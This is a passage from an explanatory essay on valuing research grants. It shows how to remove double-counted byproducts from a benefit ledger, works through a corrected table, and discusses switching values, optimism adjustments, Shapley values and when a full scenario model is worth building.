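A written note can prevent the 5-unit pathway overlap for the tool, but it can also give false reassurance. In the health surveys discussed earlier, telling people to include or ignore lost income usually changed their answers only slightly. Asking the expert for p with and without the tool helps check whether they followed the note. Naming the tool may also make it seem more important than it is, so the note should mention other things the agenda needs, such as computing power.

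### Benefits without a figure

The two grants might have benefits that nobody can value with confidence, such as better relations between rival laboratories. Florio and colleagues deliberately leave unmeasurable effects out of their model, which they present as a complement to the scientific case for a project. *The Green Book* tells officials to describe such benefits separately, and suggests calculating how large a benefit would have to be to change the decision, a figure it calls a switching value.

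The rival plan in the running example is worth 45 units, 9.32 more than the two grants. If better relations would arise whether or not the agenda succeeded, and V left them out, they would need to be worth at least 9.32 units to change the choice. A funder may not know their value, but could still judge whether they are worth almost twice as much as the tool's benefit to outside users, which is 5 units.

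A benefit that the total already includes should be listed beside it, with a note of who uses the benefit, in which branch, and how it produces value. Otherwise, a reader could give grants that train researchers extra credit for "a stronger research community" without realising that the total already counts this benefit as those researchers' later work.

### The corrected ledger

The naive estimate has seven lines. Three of them disappear, three become slightly smaller, and one stays the same.

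| Line | Who benefits | Naive | Corrected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda reaches its goal | Everyone affected | 20 | 20 | 0.02 × 1,000 |
| The tool makes success more likely | The agenda's team | 5 | 0 | The 2% already allows for the tool |
| The concept makes success more likely | The agenda's team | 10 | 0 | The 2% already allows for the concept |
| Researchers trained by the field-building grant | Later employers and others | 8 | 0 | The agenda's line covers the same people and work |
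| Researchers trained by the agenda | Later employers and others | 8 | 7.84 | V covers their work if the agenda succeeds |
| Other uses of the tool | Outside users | 5 | 4.9 | V covers these uses if the agenda succeeds |
| Other uses of the concept | Other research teams | 3 | 2.94 | V covers these uses if the agenda succeeds |
| Total | | 59 | 35.68 | |

The three deletions reduce the total from 59 to 36, and multiplying the remaining byproducts by 98% removes the last 0.32 of double counting. Since the estimate covers both grants, the estimator could have deleted the agenda's line for researchers instead of the field-building one. A neutral label such as "researchers trained by the two grants" would be even better.

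### Corrections that remove real value

After finding 23.32 units of double counting, an estimator might suspect every byproduct and delete the tool's outside uses along with its contribution to success. That would be a mistake, because no other line covers those outside uses if the agenda fails. The deletion would lower the total from 35.68 to 30.78, so a funder whose best alternative was worth 33 units would reject the better plan.

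Halving the byproducts in the corrected ledger "to be safe" would also remove real value, reducing them from 15.68 units to 7.84 after the estimator has already removed the overlaps. According to the IADB post, multiplying a cost or benefit by an arbitrary number such as 0.7 gives decision-makers no additional information. Halving both plans' total estimates would not fix the naive comparison either. The agenda would fall from 59 units to 29.5 and the rival from 45 to 22.5, so the funder would still choose the wrong plan.

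A reduction is reasonable when past results support it. *The Green Book* requires officials to allow for optimism, preferably by using the average difference between earlier forecasts and results. Suppose similar research tools had attracted 30% less outside use than their makers predicted. If the 5 units came from such a prediction, the estimator could reduce the tool's line from 4.9 to 3.43 and leave the other lines unchanged. *The Green Book* also has officials shrink the adjustment as they deal with specific risks, so the estimator could make a smaller cut if several outside groups had already tested the tool and planned to use it.

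Shapley values can lead to a similar mistake. In the earlier example where each grant can achieve something alone, the field-building grant has a Shapley value of 5 units but adds 6 if the agenda grant is already certain. The field-building grant costs $2M, so it adds 3 units per $1M, and a funder who requires 2.75 should approve it. The Shapley value gives only 2.5 per $1M, so a funder using it would wrongly reject the grant to avoid a double count that this decision doesn't involve.

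### A full model or a short ledger?

The corrected ledger needs only five inputs: p, V and the values of three byproducts. A full scenario model could also include whether the tool works, whether the team finds its concept and whether the training programme attracts good people. With two possibilities for each, and success or failure at the end, there would be 16 outcomes to estimate.

A larger model is worth building when the funder can make decisions along the way. In the earlier three-stage example, the team had a 20% chance of finding the concept it needed. Suppose it spends $4M of a $10M grant looking for the concept, and the other $6M only if it finds one. The expected cost is then $4M + 0.20 × $6M = $5.2M. Comparing the project's 20 units with the full $10M, as in a simple ledger, would understate its return by almost half.

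The disadvantage is that most of the additional inputs may be guesses. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* describes a detailed model of research that persuades donors to spend their money better. The model's six main parts include the chance of finding a donor, the chance that the donor follows the advice, and the number of years the research deserves credit for. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that much of this is guesswork and that doubling the years of credit doubles the estimated cost-effectiveness. The model also assumes a single actor, so it would not show whether two research groups were claiming credit for the same change in a donor's spending.

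Errors can be hard to notice in a calculation with many parts. Two of Rethink Priorities' worked examples list the same staffing inputs, but one gives a cost of about $88,000 per project and the other gives about $115,000, which is what the inputs come to. Using the higher figure in the first example would raise the cost per year of healthy life gained from about $89 to $114. Readers can find the discrepancy only because Rethink Priorities published its inputs.

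*The Green Book* recommends matching the effort of an appraisal to the size and risk of the decision, and warns that advanced methods can introduce "spurious accuracy" when they depend on estimated probabilities. When an agenda's success rate is mostly guesswork, a short ledger seems the better starting point. The estimator can then calculate which changes in the inputs would alter the decision. In the running example, the two grants match the rival plan's 45 units if p is about 2.95% instead of 2%. If the expert could just as easily have said 3%, adding more outcomes to the model will not settle the choice unless it also brings better evidence about p.
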